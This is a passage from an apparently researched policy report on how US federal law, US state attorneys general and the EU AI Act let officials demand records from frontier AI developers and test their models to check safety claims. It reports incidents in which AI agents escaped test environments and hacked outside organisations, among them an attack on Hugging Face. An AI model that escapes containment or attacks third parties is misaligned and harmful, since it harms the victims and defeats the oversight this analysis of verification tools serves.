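- The duty fell on American citizens and permanent residents, on organisations formed under American law, and on anyone located in the United States. A developer in China with no American presence had no duty to report.

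### Could Commerce have caught a false answer?

Under the proposed section, the Bureau would have received only what the company itself wrote. The section contains no procedure for testing a model, inspecting a company's records or premises, or questioning anyone under oath. The Bureau could have rejected an incomplete answer, but it would have had no similar procedure for a complete but false one.

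The proposal still left the Bureau two ways to check companies' answers. The more promising was the open list of topics it could ask about. Under section 4.2, Commerce could require "information, reports, or records", so the Bureau could probably have used a question to ask for documents such as job logs. This would have let it check answers under the rule, provided that companies accepted a request for files as a question. The notice does not show that the Bureau planned to do this.

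The cluster reports offered another check, because the owner of a cluster is often a different company from the developer who trains on it. If a developer rented its chips, the cloud company would have reported the cluster and the developer would have reported the run. The Bureau could have compared the two. Suppose the cloud company reported a cluster capable of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Over a 90-day quarter, which has about 7.8 million seconds, the most it could perform is

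$$2 \times 10^{20} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{27} \text{ operations}$$

Like a computing bill, the cloud company's report sets only an upper limit, so a false figure of 0.9 × 10²⁶ would fit it just as well as the true figure of 3 × 10²⁶.

The comparison would have been better at exposing developers who did not file at all. A cluster at the threshold can reach 10²⁶ operations within a month. If a cloud company reported such a cluster and nobody reported a large training run, the Bureau would have had an obvious reason to ask what the chips were doing. The comparison could not have checked the claims about weapons and escapes, because no second company would have filed reports on them.

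### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in another order, he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his AI policy. The Bureau had closed its comment period in October 2024 but had not issued a final rule, and it does not appear to have issued one since. Bullock had expected the Bureau to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course.

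The regular reporting therefore never began, and the survey of January 2024 was the only mandatory collection that the programme produced.

Trump revoked Biden's instruction to use Section 705 on AI companies, but the section itself was unaffected because a president cannot repeal a statute. The Bureau also kept its authority to use the section, which came from Executive Order 13603, a general 2012 order that delegates the President's powers under the Act to government departments. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described that order as current.

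### What section 705 allows

The statute grants much broader powers than the proposed rule used, since the rule relied only on the power to require reports. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* entitles the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, make people keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property".

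| Power in section 705 | In the proposed 2024 rule? | What it could show about a developer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports | Yes: quarterly notices and written answers | The company's own account |
| Require record-keeping | No | Nothing directly, but logs would still exist when officials asked for them |
| Subpoena documents | No | Job logs, raw test results, a cloud company's invoices |
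| Take sworn testimony | No | What employees knew about an escape |
| Inspect records, premises or property | No | Records that the company did not select |

These powers apply to "any person", so officials could also seek information from people and companies other than the developer. Officials who doubted the imaginary developer's computation figure could subpoena the company that rented it the chips. Those investigating an escape could ask a network operator for its connection records or question a former employee. The state reporting laws described above give officials no similar powers.

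It is less clear whether officials could use section 705 to test a model. A model's weights are arguably the developer's "property", and inspecting a machine often involves running it. But the word "inspection" appears beside books and records, and putting thousands of questions to a model looks more like an experiment. The section also does not require the company to lend computers or engineers, and inspectors would struggle to test a frontier model without them. A court might accept a short demonstration on the company's own machines more readily than a full evaluation. For the claim about biological weapons, officials could reliably use section 705 to obtain the company's existing test records, but they might not be able to use it to get new tests done.

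Information demanded under the Defense Production Act must be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to administering or enforcing the Act. Regulations must ensure that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and that no federal or "other responsible agency" already has adequate and authoritative data.

The condition about existing data could cause disputes now that states collect reports. A developer might object that California's Office of Emergency Services already holds its summaries of the risks from internal use. Officials could reply that a company's own unchecked summary is neither adequate nor authoritative. The officials' argument seems stronger, at least when the inquiry is meant to check the summary.

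A survey must also carry a valid approval number from the White House budget office. Without one, a separate law on government paperwork bars penalties for ignoring the survey. In 2024 the Bureau planned to rely on an approval it already held for its industrial surveys.

If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the President can ask a federal district court to order them to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The President can also seek an injunction against anyone who is violating the Act or is about to. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. At $2 per chip-hour, the imaginary developer would spend $10,000 on computing every three minutes, so any deterrent effect has to come from the prison term and the court order.

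A company can usually avoid handing over its original records by giving officials a copy that it certifies under oath to be true and correct, or by agreeing with them on what the records contain. A sworn copy is good for checking, because anyone who deletes an awkward line from a log must then swear that the log is complete. An agreed statement is much weaker, because it may replace the records with a description that the company helped to write.

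If a company asks for **confidential treatment**, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this ban faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. The Bureau promised this protection for everything it received under the 2024 rule.

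The secrecy probably makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive material, and some of it, such as instructions for attacking a model, should stay secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders such as the Midas Project from helping to check what companies submit, so a contradiction would go unnoticed unless officials had the time and expertise to find it.

### The legal objections

Several prominent Republicans called Biden's use of the Act unlawful soon after he signed the order. The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation made this argument in its comment to the Bureau on the proposed rule, which Bullock discusses. It said the Act is an emergency law that presidents should not use outside emergencies for purposes with no direct connection to defence production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern in 1992, just after signing a bill renewing the Act. He complained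 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, replies that critics can reasonably call the rule bad policy but will struggle to show that it was illegal. The Act is not limited to emergencies or to boosting military production. Over the years, Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy production, space and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act's broad powers, including to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese companies from buying stakes in American semiconductor firms.

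Those examples support him less than they seem to, because they involved other powers in the Act. The history of section 705 itself is better evidence. In 2003, 11 years after Bush's complaint, Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes gathering information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Such studies are mostly done in peacetime, so it would be odd for Congress to add that sentence if the power existed only in emergencies.

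A bill now before Congress also suggests that existing law does not require an emergency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would allow the government to put its orders first only in declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service lists no such limit among the bill's changes to the information power. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an old law means, but its drafters evidently thought they had to add an emergency condition.

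Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention, under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. He objects to subsidies for favoured industries. A survey costs a company much less than a subsidy to its competitor, but the Bureau's case for the AI rule depended on the same wide definition.

The other legal objection is that the Bureau was turning one-off studies into permanent supervision. Bullock accepts that this was new but answers that nothing in section 705 forbids a continuous survey. The wording supports him, because Congress let the President require "reports" and "the keeping of such records" by regulation. Record-keeping is a continuing duty, and regulations normally stay in force until changed.

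The open list of topics was more vulnerable to challenge. Section 705 requires the scope and purpose of an inquiry to be defined before it begins, and a standing inquiry whose questions "may not be limited to" the stated subjects hardly has a defined scope. The Bureau could have solved this by defining the scope for each questionnaire. Unless it did, a company would have had a decent argument for refusing to answer a particular question.

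Every question would also have needed a link to national defence. In its notice, the Bureau argued that armed forces will build AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needs to know which models exist, whether they behave reliably and whether an enemy could tamper with them. This argument covers most questions about security and reliability. The Bureau justified asking about tests of dangerous capabilities by arguing that foreign adversaries might use the models, and that the results would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures. This link to defence is less direct, but Congress left the judgement of what is "necessary or appropriate" to the President's discretion, and a court would probably not reject a reasonable argument only because it is indirect.

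No court seems to have ruled on any of this. Bullock thought only a company subject to the rule could realistically sue, and none looked eager to. In its comment, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, clearer definitions and careful handling of the data. OpenAI asked the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure and verify that safe and reliable AI remains available. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting in principle, and both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

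The companies' attitude does not show how they would respond to the stronger powers. Answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and a company that believes it is honest has little reason to fight one. If officials suspect a company of lying and subpoena its raw logs, it has much more to lose and could raise all of these objections. The government might therefore have to defend its reading of section 705 for the first time during an urgent investigation.

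### The position in December 2026

President Trump has said that the government already has the powers it needs. In September, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump had named the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws as ways to rein in threats from AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested such Cold War tools on frontier models. That month Trump also dismissed calls for new guardrails, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

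His claim is partly right about information. The text of section 705 would let officials demand nearly all the evidence they would need to check the imaginary developer's claims about computation and escapes. The Bureau could also send out a new AI survey without writing a new rule, as it did in January 2024, and it still runs surveys. In November 2026 it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to making military parts with 3D printing and similar methods. The announcement appears in a notice that Newsroom America files under the Defense Production Act. But no programme now uses the power to collect evidence from frontier AI developers, and Trump himself ended the only recent one.

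Section 705, which authorizes the surveys, may also expire soon. Congress let most of the Act lapse in October and November 2025, revived it until 30 January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September. The current extension, which GovCon Wire reports passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, runs only to 11 December. As of 5 December 2026, that left six days, while Biden's Commerce Department needed 88 days to get from the executive order to the first survey.

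Section 705 gives the President the power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which on its face would extend it until 11 December 2028. However, according to a note in the U.S. Code, section 705 itself terminates under the Act's general sunset. If the whole section ends on 11 December 2026, the two-year clause ends with it.

There are arguments for both readings. Courts try to give every clause some effect, and a clause about the two years after the Act ends would have none if it expired with the Act. But Congress left section 705 off its list of exceptions to the sunset. The clause is probably a leftover. None of the amendments listed in the Code's notes added it, so it seems to date from 1950, and Congress has renewed the Act's provisions at least 53 times since then.

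Even if the clause preserves the power after a lapse, the power would be narrower in practice, because officials could still demand only what they needed to administer or enforce the Act, and most of the Act would no longer be in force. They could demand information to investigate an old violation, but a new survey of AI developers would be much harder to justify. The government can still prosecute offences committed before the Act expired.

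H.R. 7688, the House bill, would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. The Congressional Research Service describes three other changes that would affect AI companies. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is what the imaginary developer spends on computing in half an hour. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI and other technologies affect activities essential to the national defence. And the President could not use the information power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose loss or disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness.

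This last change could hinder checking. Officials investigating misuse would want records of how the public uses a model, which contain many medical questions, work problems and private confessions. Logs from a sealed test environment should contain far less personal material, so an inquiry into an escape from one would be easier. The bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, also offered it as an addition to the annual defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Congress used a defence bill to extend the Act in December 2025.

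### A permanent power in military law

If section 705 lapses, the President can still use section 4818 of title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, a little-known substitute with no expiry date. It gives him almost the same powers, in almost the same words, to require reports and record-keeping, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, and inspect records, premises and property. It also has similar conditions about scope and existing data, a similar confidentiality rule and a maximum prison term of one year.

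Section 4818 differs in the purpose the information must serve, which is to help carry out the provisions of title 10 on the *national technology and industrial base*. Congress defined this base as the people and organisations engaged in research, development, production, services or information technology in the United States and a few allied countries. An AI developer easily fits that definition. The same part of the law directs the Defense Department to assess whether the base can meet military needs, so officials could plausibly ask which models exist, how much computing power they rely on, how secure their weights are and how reliably they behave.

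They would have more trouble justifying questions that concern only the public. Whether a consumer chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen or a test agent broke into a private company matters somewhat to national security, but less to the military's ability to get what it needs. The argument would be easier to make about a developer that sells to the armed forces.

Section 4818 also requires the government to issue regulations before using it, and the Bureau based its survey programme on the Defense Production Act instead. There seems to be no public example of a president using section 4818 on an AI company. The section could probably support another survey like that of January 2024. Using it to inspect an unwilling developer's offices would raise all the untested questions about section 705, as well as the question of constitutional limits on searches, and section 4818 has a narrower purpose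 than section 705.

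## Demands for documents and answers

No federal official seems to have used section 705 to get information from a frontier AI developer since the January 2024 survey. The European Commission gained the power to demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act in August 2026 and started using it within a month. US state attorneys general have powers that in some ways reach further, although legislators wrote them long before anyone was selling AI models.

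### How an Article 91 request works

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, does not require an incident or a complaint first.

The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. According to the Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who advise the AI Office and alert it to systemic risks. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its own tasks. The Commission "may" then send the request, but it can decline. This route could still be valuable because a specialist outside the regulator who notices that a company's published results look odd can try to get the records behind them.

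Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider. Article 91 does not specify what the dialogue involves, and the provider has no right to one. Christoph describes a similar dialogue that can come before a model evaluation, in which the Office asks about internal testing and safeguards. In a dialogue before a document request, officials could find out which systems keep logs, for how long and in what format, and then ask for those logs by name. But the company also learns early what officials are interested in, and Article 91 does not require it to preserve records from that moment.

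The formal request must then state five things:

- its legal basis
- its purpose
- what information the Commission requires
- the deadline
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum deadline, so the Commission can give a company three days to send a log file and two months to answer a long questionnaire.

The Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must already keep under Articles 53 and 55, such as descriptions of training and evaluation results, and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This additional information seems to include raw logs, contracts, internal messages and early drafts, if officials can connect them to a duty in the Act.

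The provider must supply what the Commission asks for. Its legal representatives or lawyers answer on its behalf. Nobody has to swear to the answer, and the engineer who knows the facts need not sign it, but the company is fully responsible if the answer is wrong, "incomplete" or "misleading". Those last two words cover selective answers as well as lies. If a developer ran five tests and the Commission asks for all of them, sending four is an incomplete answer, even though describing only four in a voluntary blog post might be lawful.

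Under the regulation on proceedings, the European Commission can send requests before it opens a formal case. It can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The biggest gap is that Article 91 covers only "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". The Commission cannot use it to demand records from the company that rented the developer its chips, the firm that helped run its tests, or a former employee. The regulation on proceedings does provide for outsiders to supply documents voluntarily. But anyone who does so accepts that the Commission may show the documents to the accused company or its outside lawyers and experts, and a supplier might well hesitate to accept this if the developer is its largest customer.

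### Demands that can contradict the company

Officials are most likely to catch a false claim when they ask for records made for another purpose, before anyone knew a regulator would read them. The table applies this to the imaginary developer's three claims.

| Claim | A question that gets another company-written account | A demand that gets evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations | How much computation did you use? | The job logs behind the released weights, and the cloud company's invoices for the same months |
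| Tests found no serious help with biological weapons | Summarise your tests and results. | Every answer from every such test since March, with the graders' first scores and the outside testers' invoices |
| No agent has escaped since July | How do you contain your agents? | The firewall's records of outgoing connections, and the register of all test runs |

Each demand in the last column asks for at least two sets of records that should agree. If the outside testers billed for ten rounds of weapons tests but the developer sends results from eight, officials can ask about the other two without understanding biology. A register that lists 141,006 test runs should match a folder of 141,006 transcripts, and if the folder is 16 short, officials should ask for the missing 16 first.

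Job logs can expose a developer that understates how much computation it used to train a model, which a computing bill cannot do. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called *checkpoints*, and a good job log records which checkpoint each job started from and which one it saved. An official can find the job that saved the released weights, then the job that saved that job's starting checkpoint, and so on back to the start of training. Adding up the chip-hours of these jobs gives a lower limit on the computation used.

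Suppose the imaginary developer had claimed 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to stay under the American threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, that would take about 62 million chip-hours. If the jobs in the chain add up to 208 million, the developer cannot attribute the difference to unrelated experiments, because the released model descends from every job in the chain.

Asking for everything also matters when the event is rare. Anthropic found three incidents in its 141,006 test runs. If each of them took place in a single run, an official who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had this chance of coming across at least one:

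$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{141{,}006}\right)^3 \approx 2\%$$

The official would have had to read about 29,000 to have an even chance. A program could search the complete connection records for outside addresses far more quickly, but officials can run one only if they have asked for those records in a form that a computer can search.

### Records that nobody finds

Even a well-drafted demand relies on the company to search its own files. The company decides which machines to search, which dates to cover and which words to look for, and it can make honest mistakes. Anthropic, for example, reported three incidents in July, then widened its review, confirmed a fourth and found that such incidents went back to January, according to 金融界's *欧盟委员会称已收到OpenAI和Anthropic答复* (2026). This is a machine-written item on a Chinese financial news site, so the details need better confirmation. If they are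 right, an official who had asked on 30 July for a list of every incident would have received an honest answer that omitted the fourth.

Officials can reduce this risk by asking the company how it searched. If the answer names the systems, dates and search terms, an outside engineer can spot what is missing, and the company can later be fined if the answer is false. Officials cannot remove the risk, because Article 91 does not let them search the company's computers themselves.

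The other weakness is that a request must specify what information the Commission requires, and officials can hardly specify records they don't know exist. In July 2026, they would have known to ask OpenAI about the week of the Hugging Face attack but not about the warning signs of May and June, which OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

One solution is to send two requests. The first is for an inventory of every system that logs what agents do, every team that reviews those logs, and every alert since January, with its date and a one-line description. The second is for the records behind whichever entries look interesting. The company writes the inventory, so it could leave something out, but the inventory is precise enough that a single missing log discovered later would show it to be incomplete.

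### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as questionnaires, mostly about safety and copyright, and as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission did not name the companies.

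In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, Constantin reports. The first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, presumably the same three.

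The questions have not been published, so it is hard to judge how well they would work as checks. The reported question about test environments is not encouraging, because in June Anthropic would have answered it wrongly in good faith. It would be much more useful if the Office had also asked for connection records. Answers about external evaluation are easier to check because the evaluators have their own copies of their findings, but they would have to volunteer those copies to the Office.

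Unlike a demand to a single company, a questionnaire to 30 companies does let officials compare answers. If 28 companies keep their agents' connection logs for a year and two keep them for a week, the Office knows to question those two further.

The 9 October meeting was a special session on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents may go unreported, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an article on the incident-tracking site Bot Mutiny. If many incidents do go unreported, requests about known incidents will miss much of the problem.

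Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It said the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests because it was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered. The Office's objection to them is not publicly known. The documents may have contained too little detail, or the Office may have wanted the same facts in a form that exposes the companies to fines if they are false. Either would be a good reason to switch to formal requests under Article 91.

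The EU asked the two companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg's sources, whose account is summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The question about victims matters legally because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that are still in testing, and an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. A company that reports no European victims therefore strengthens its argument that the Act does not apply to it.

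The Commission can check OpenAI's answer with Hugging Face, which investigated the breach itself and has customers in the EU. Anthropic's answer would be harder to check. The two victims the company had reached by July had noticed nothing, so they may have few records of their own, and the Commission would need Anthropic to identify the victims before it could question them.

Both companies had replied by 4 December, when a spokesperson said that the Commission was "currently assessing" the answers. Bloomberg reported the same day that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that the proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission had announced no proceedings as of 5 December, and it has not said whether either company's answers contradicted that company's earlier statements.

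According to Stanciuc, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could argue this even if both replies are entirely true, so opening proceedings would not in itself mean that it had found a false statement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
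| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The Office sends its first requests, to more than 30 companies |
| 9 October | Virkkunen describes the topics to the scientific panel |
| 14 October | Euronews reports formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 4 December | The Commission confirms that it has both replies; Bloomberg reports that it is preparing proceedings |

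### Subpoenas from attorneys general

California's Attorney General can demand evidence without relying on SB 53. Section 11180 of the state's Government Code lets the head of each state department investigate matters under the department's jurisdiction, and the Attorney General heads the Department of Justice. Section 11181 lets a department head inspect and copy records, send written questions, subpoena documents and witnesses, and take testimony under oath. If someone refuses, the Attorney General can ask a superior court to order them to comply.

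The Attorney General does not need proof of a violation before demanding documents or answers. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be reasonably relevant to an inquiry the agency has authority to make, and must not be too indefinite. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so investigating whether a developer violated it should be within the Attorney General's authority.

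Unlike an Article 91 request, these subpoenas can go to a cloud company, an outside tester or a former employee, and they can require a witness to answer follow-up questions under oath. An investigator who doubted a developer's account of an escape could subpoena its engineers one at a time and compare what they remember. But as in Europe, a company that receives a subpoena for documents searches its own files.

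New York's Attorney General has a similar power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows the office to issue subpoenas and take evidence about repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The statute counts conduct as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, so a single false statement in one report could qualify. The Attorney General could probably also subpoena the unredacted safety documents that the RAISE Act requires companies to keep.

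The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services is in a weaker position. It could make rules requiring developers to answer its questions, but the RAISE Act does not itself give it subpoena power. The head of the Department has a general subpoena power under the Financial Services Law, which the legislature wrote with banks and insurers in mind. It is unclear whether that power extends to AI developers, and nobody can test this under the RAISE Act before 2027.

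California's Office of Emergency Services has even less power to demand information. It can ask a developer for more, but SB 53 does not oblige the developer to answer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and the lack of a duty to answer is one example. The Office might argue that its director counts as the head of a department under section 11180. There is no public sign that it has made this argument, which is uncertain because the Office is part of the governor's office.

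In practice, the Office can pass a suspicious report to the Attorney General, who can issue a subpoena. This works only if what the company chose to write makes someone at the Office suspicious.

| Who asks | Whom they can ask | Documents | Testimony under oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 91 | The model's provider | Yes | No |
| California Attorney General | Anyone with relevant evidence | Yes | Yes |
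| New York Attorney General | Anyone with relevant evidence | Yes | Yes |
| New York's new office | Large frontier developers | Only if it makes a rule | Not under the RAISE Act |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Nobody, under SB 53 | No | No |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has powers much like the attorneys general's. It can order companies to file special reports and can issue *civil investigative demands*, which work like subpoenas. In January 2024, the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to describe their partnerships with cloud companies, and it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet in the same inquiry. Asking both sides about a deal's terms lets the agency compare their accounts. In September 2025, the agency demanded information from seven companies about how chatbots affect children and teenagers, according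 to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

The FTC has since turned to the events of the summer. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. That was the day of Virkkunen's Dublin speech, so the EU and the FTC were demanding documents about safety incidents from the same two companies at about the same time. If they could compare the answers, each would have a check that neither company controlled. There is no public evidence that they have arranged to do so.

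### Complaints and inquiries in California

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a violation, accusing OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own safety plan and need only follow it and describe it honestly. OpenAI said it was complying with the law.

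The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action has followed on that allegation or on the Midas Project's later claim that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for three releases. Because the office does not confirm its investigations, the public cannot tell whether it served a subpoena or dropped the complaint.

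The later claim would be unusually easy to settle. The Attorney General could demand every document in which OpenAI assigned a tier to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, along with the metadata showing when it was created. Documents that predate the releases would show that OpenAI had done the assessments, so the company would have a strong reason to find them and could hardly claim to have overlooked them.

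Attorney General Rob Bonta has confirmed an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not under SB 53. He named state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. He also has leverage over OpenAI from a binding agreement he signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, which requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If the committee carried out those reviews, it will have minutes and papers about the models that attacked Hugging Face, which Bonta knows to request.

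His office was already building expertise in February, when he told Reuters that he was setting up an AI accountability programme and investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had generated without people's consent (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In June, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The inquiry concerned possible harm to users (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

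Private parties may obtain some of the same records through lawsuits. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If a judge lets the case go ahead, the nonprofit's lawyers could demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53.

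## Official testing of models in the EU

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model, either with its own staff or through outside experts. Officials can then produce their own evidence rather than rely only on demanding documents, which contain evidence that the developer or another company produced.

### From suspicion to a decision to test

The AI Office needs one of two grounds to evaluate a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may test any general-purpose model to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, and it does not have to ask for documents first.

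The compliance ground gives providers a reason to answer document requests fully, because a complete answer weakens the Office's case for testing. The Act does not define "insufficient", so the Office could argue that even a long file is insufficient if it contains only the company's own summaries. The company would reply that it had supplied everything the Office asked for. For frontier models, the Office can usually avoid this dispute by relying on the systemic risk ground. The imaginary developer trained its model with 30 times the computation that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk, so the Office could use either ground.

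CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked the Commission to treat access to a model as a last resort. Article 92 supports this for compliance tests but sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk.

The model's age may also matter, as PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission's full powers over models already on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches models still in testing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not mention release.

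The Act's scientific panel of 60 experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a *qualified alert*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could apply to a model whose provider never notified the Commission. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

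An alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the provider. It can also include information that the panel gathered itself. A panel member could therefore ask a publicly available model dangerous questions and attach the answers, and the AI Office would start with evidence that the provider had not selected.

Lawmakers expected the scientific panel's alerts to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, but Article 90 does not require the Commission to act on them. The Office can also investigate without an alert. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Its members first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. There is no public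 sign that they have issued an alert.

Whichever ground it uses, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, but it does not need the Board's agreement. Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board to respond, which could delay an urgent test.

As with document requests, the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. Officials could use it to find out which versions of the model exist and what tools the company's own testers have.

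### What officials can ask for

The Act describes access to a model in very few words: through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could have spent months disputing whether that covers the weights. The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 is much more specific. Access may include:

- an API
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define but which presumably means using the model on the company's own systems
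- source code, meaning the programs that train and run the model and its filters
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the provider's employees have

Officials with access to the hosting infrastructure can see which filters operate between a user and the model, and whether they are testing the same version that customers use. With only API access, they have to rely on what the company tells them about both. They could partly check this by buying an ordinary account under another name and comparing the answers.

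The system's state includes the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while working on an answer. The review *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside testers can search activations for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter them to bring out behaviour that doesn't show up under ordinary questioning.

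The employee standard was the most contested item. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, complained that it sets "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", because companies give their staff different amounts of access. CCIA Europe called it a dangerous precedent. Both have a point about consistency, but the standard is very practical because officials do not have to know every internal tool by name, and a company can hardly claim that a form of access is technically impossible if its own engineers use it every day. The final text also makes clear that officials may ask for more access than employees have.

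Providers must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much text it produces in a given time). This sounds like a detail for engineers, but a company could ruin an evaluation through slow service without refusing anything. Suppose officials want 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 × 10⁸ tokens in total. At 50 tokens a second, this takes

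$$\frac{2 \times 10^{8}}{50} = 4 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 46 \text{ days}$$

At 5,000 tokens a second, it takes about 11 hours.

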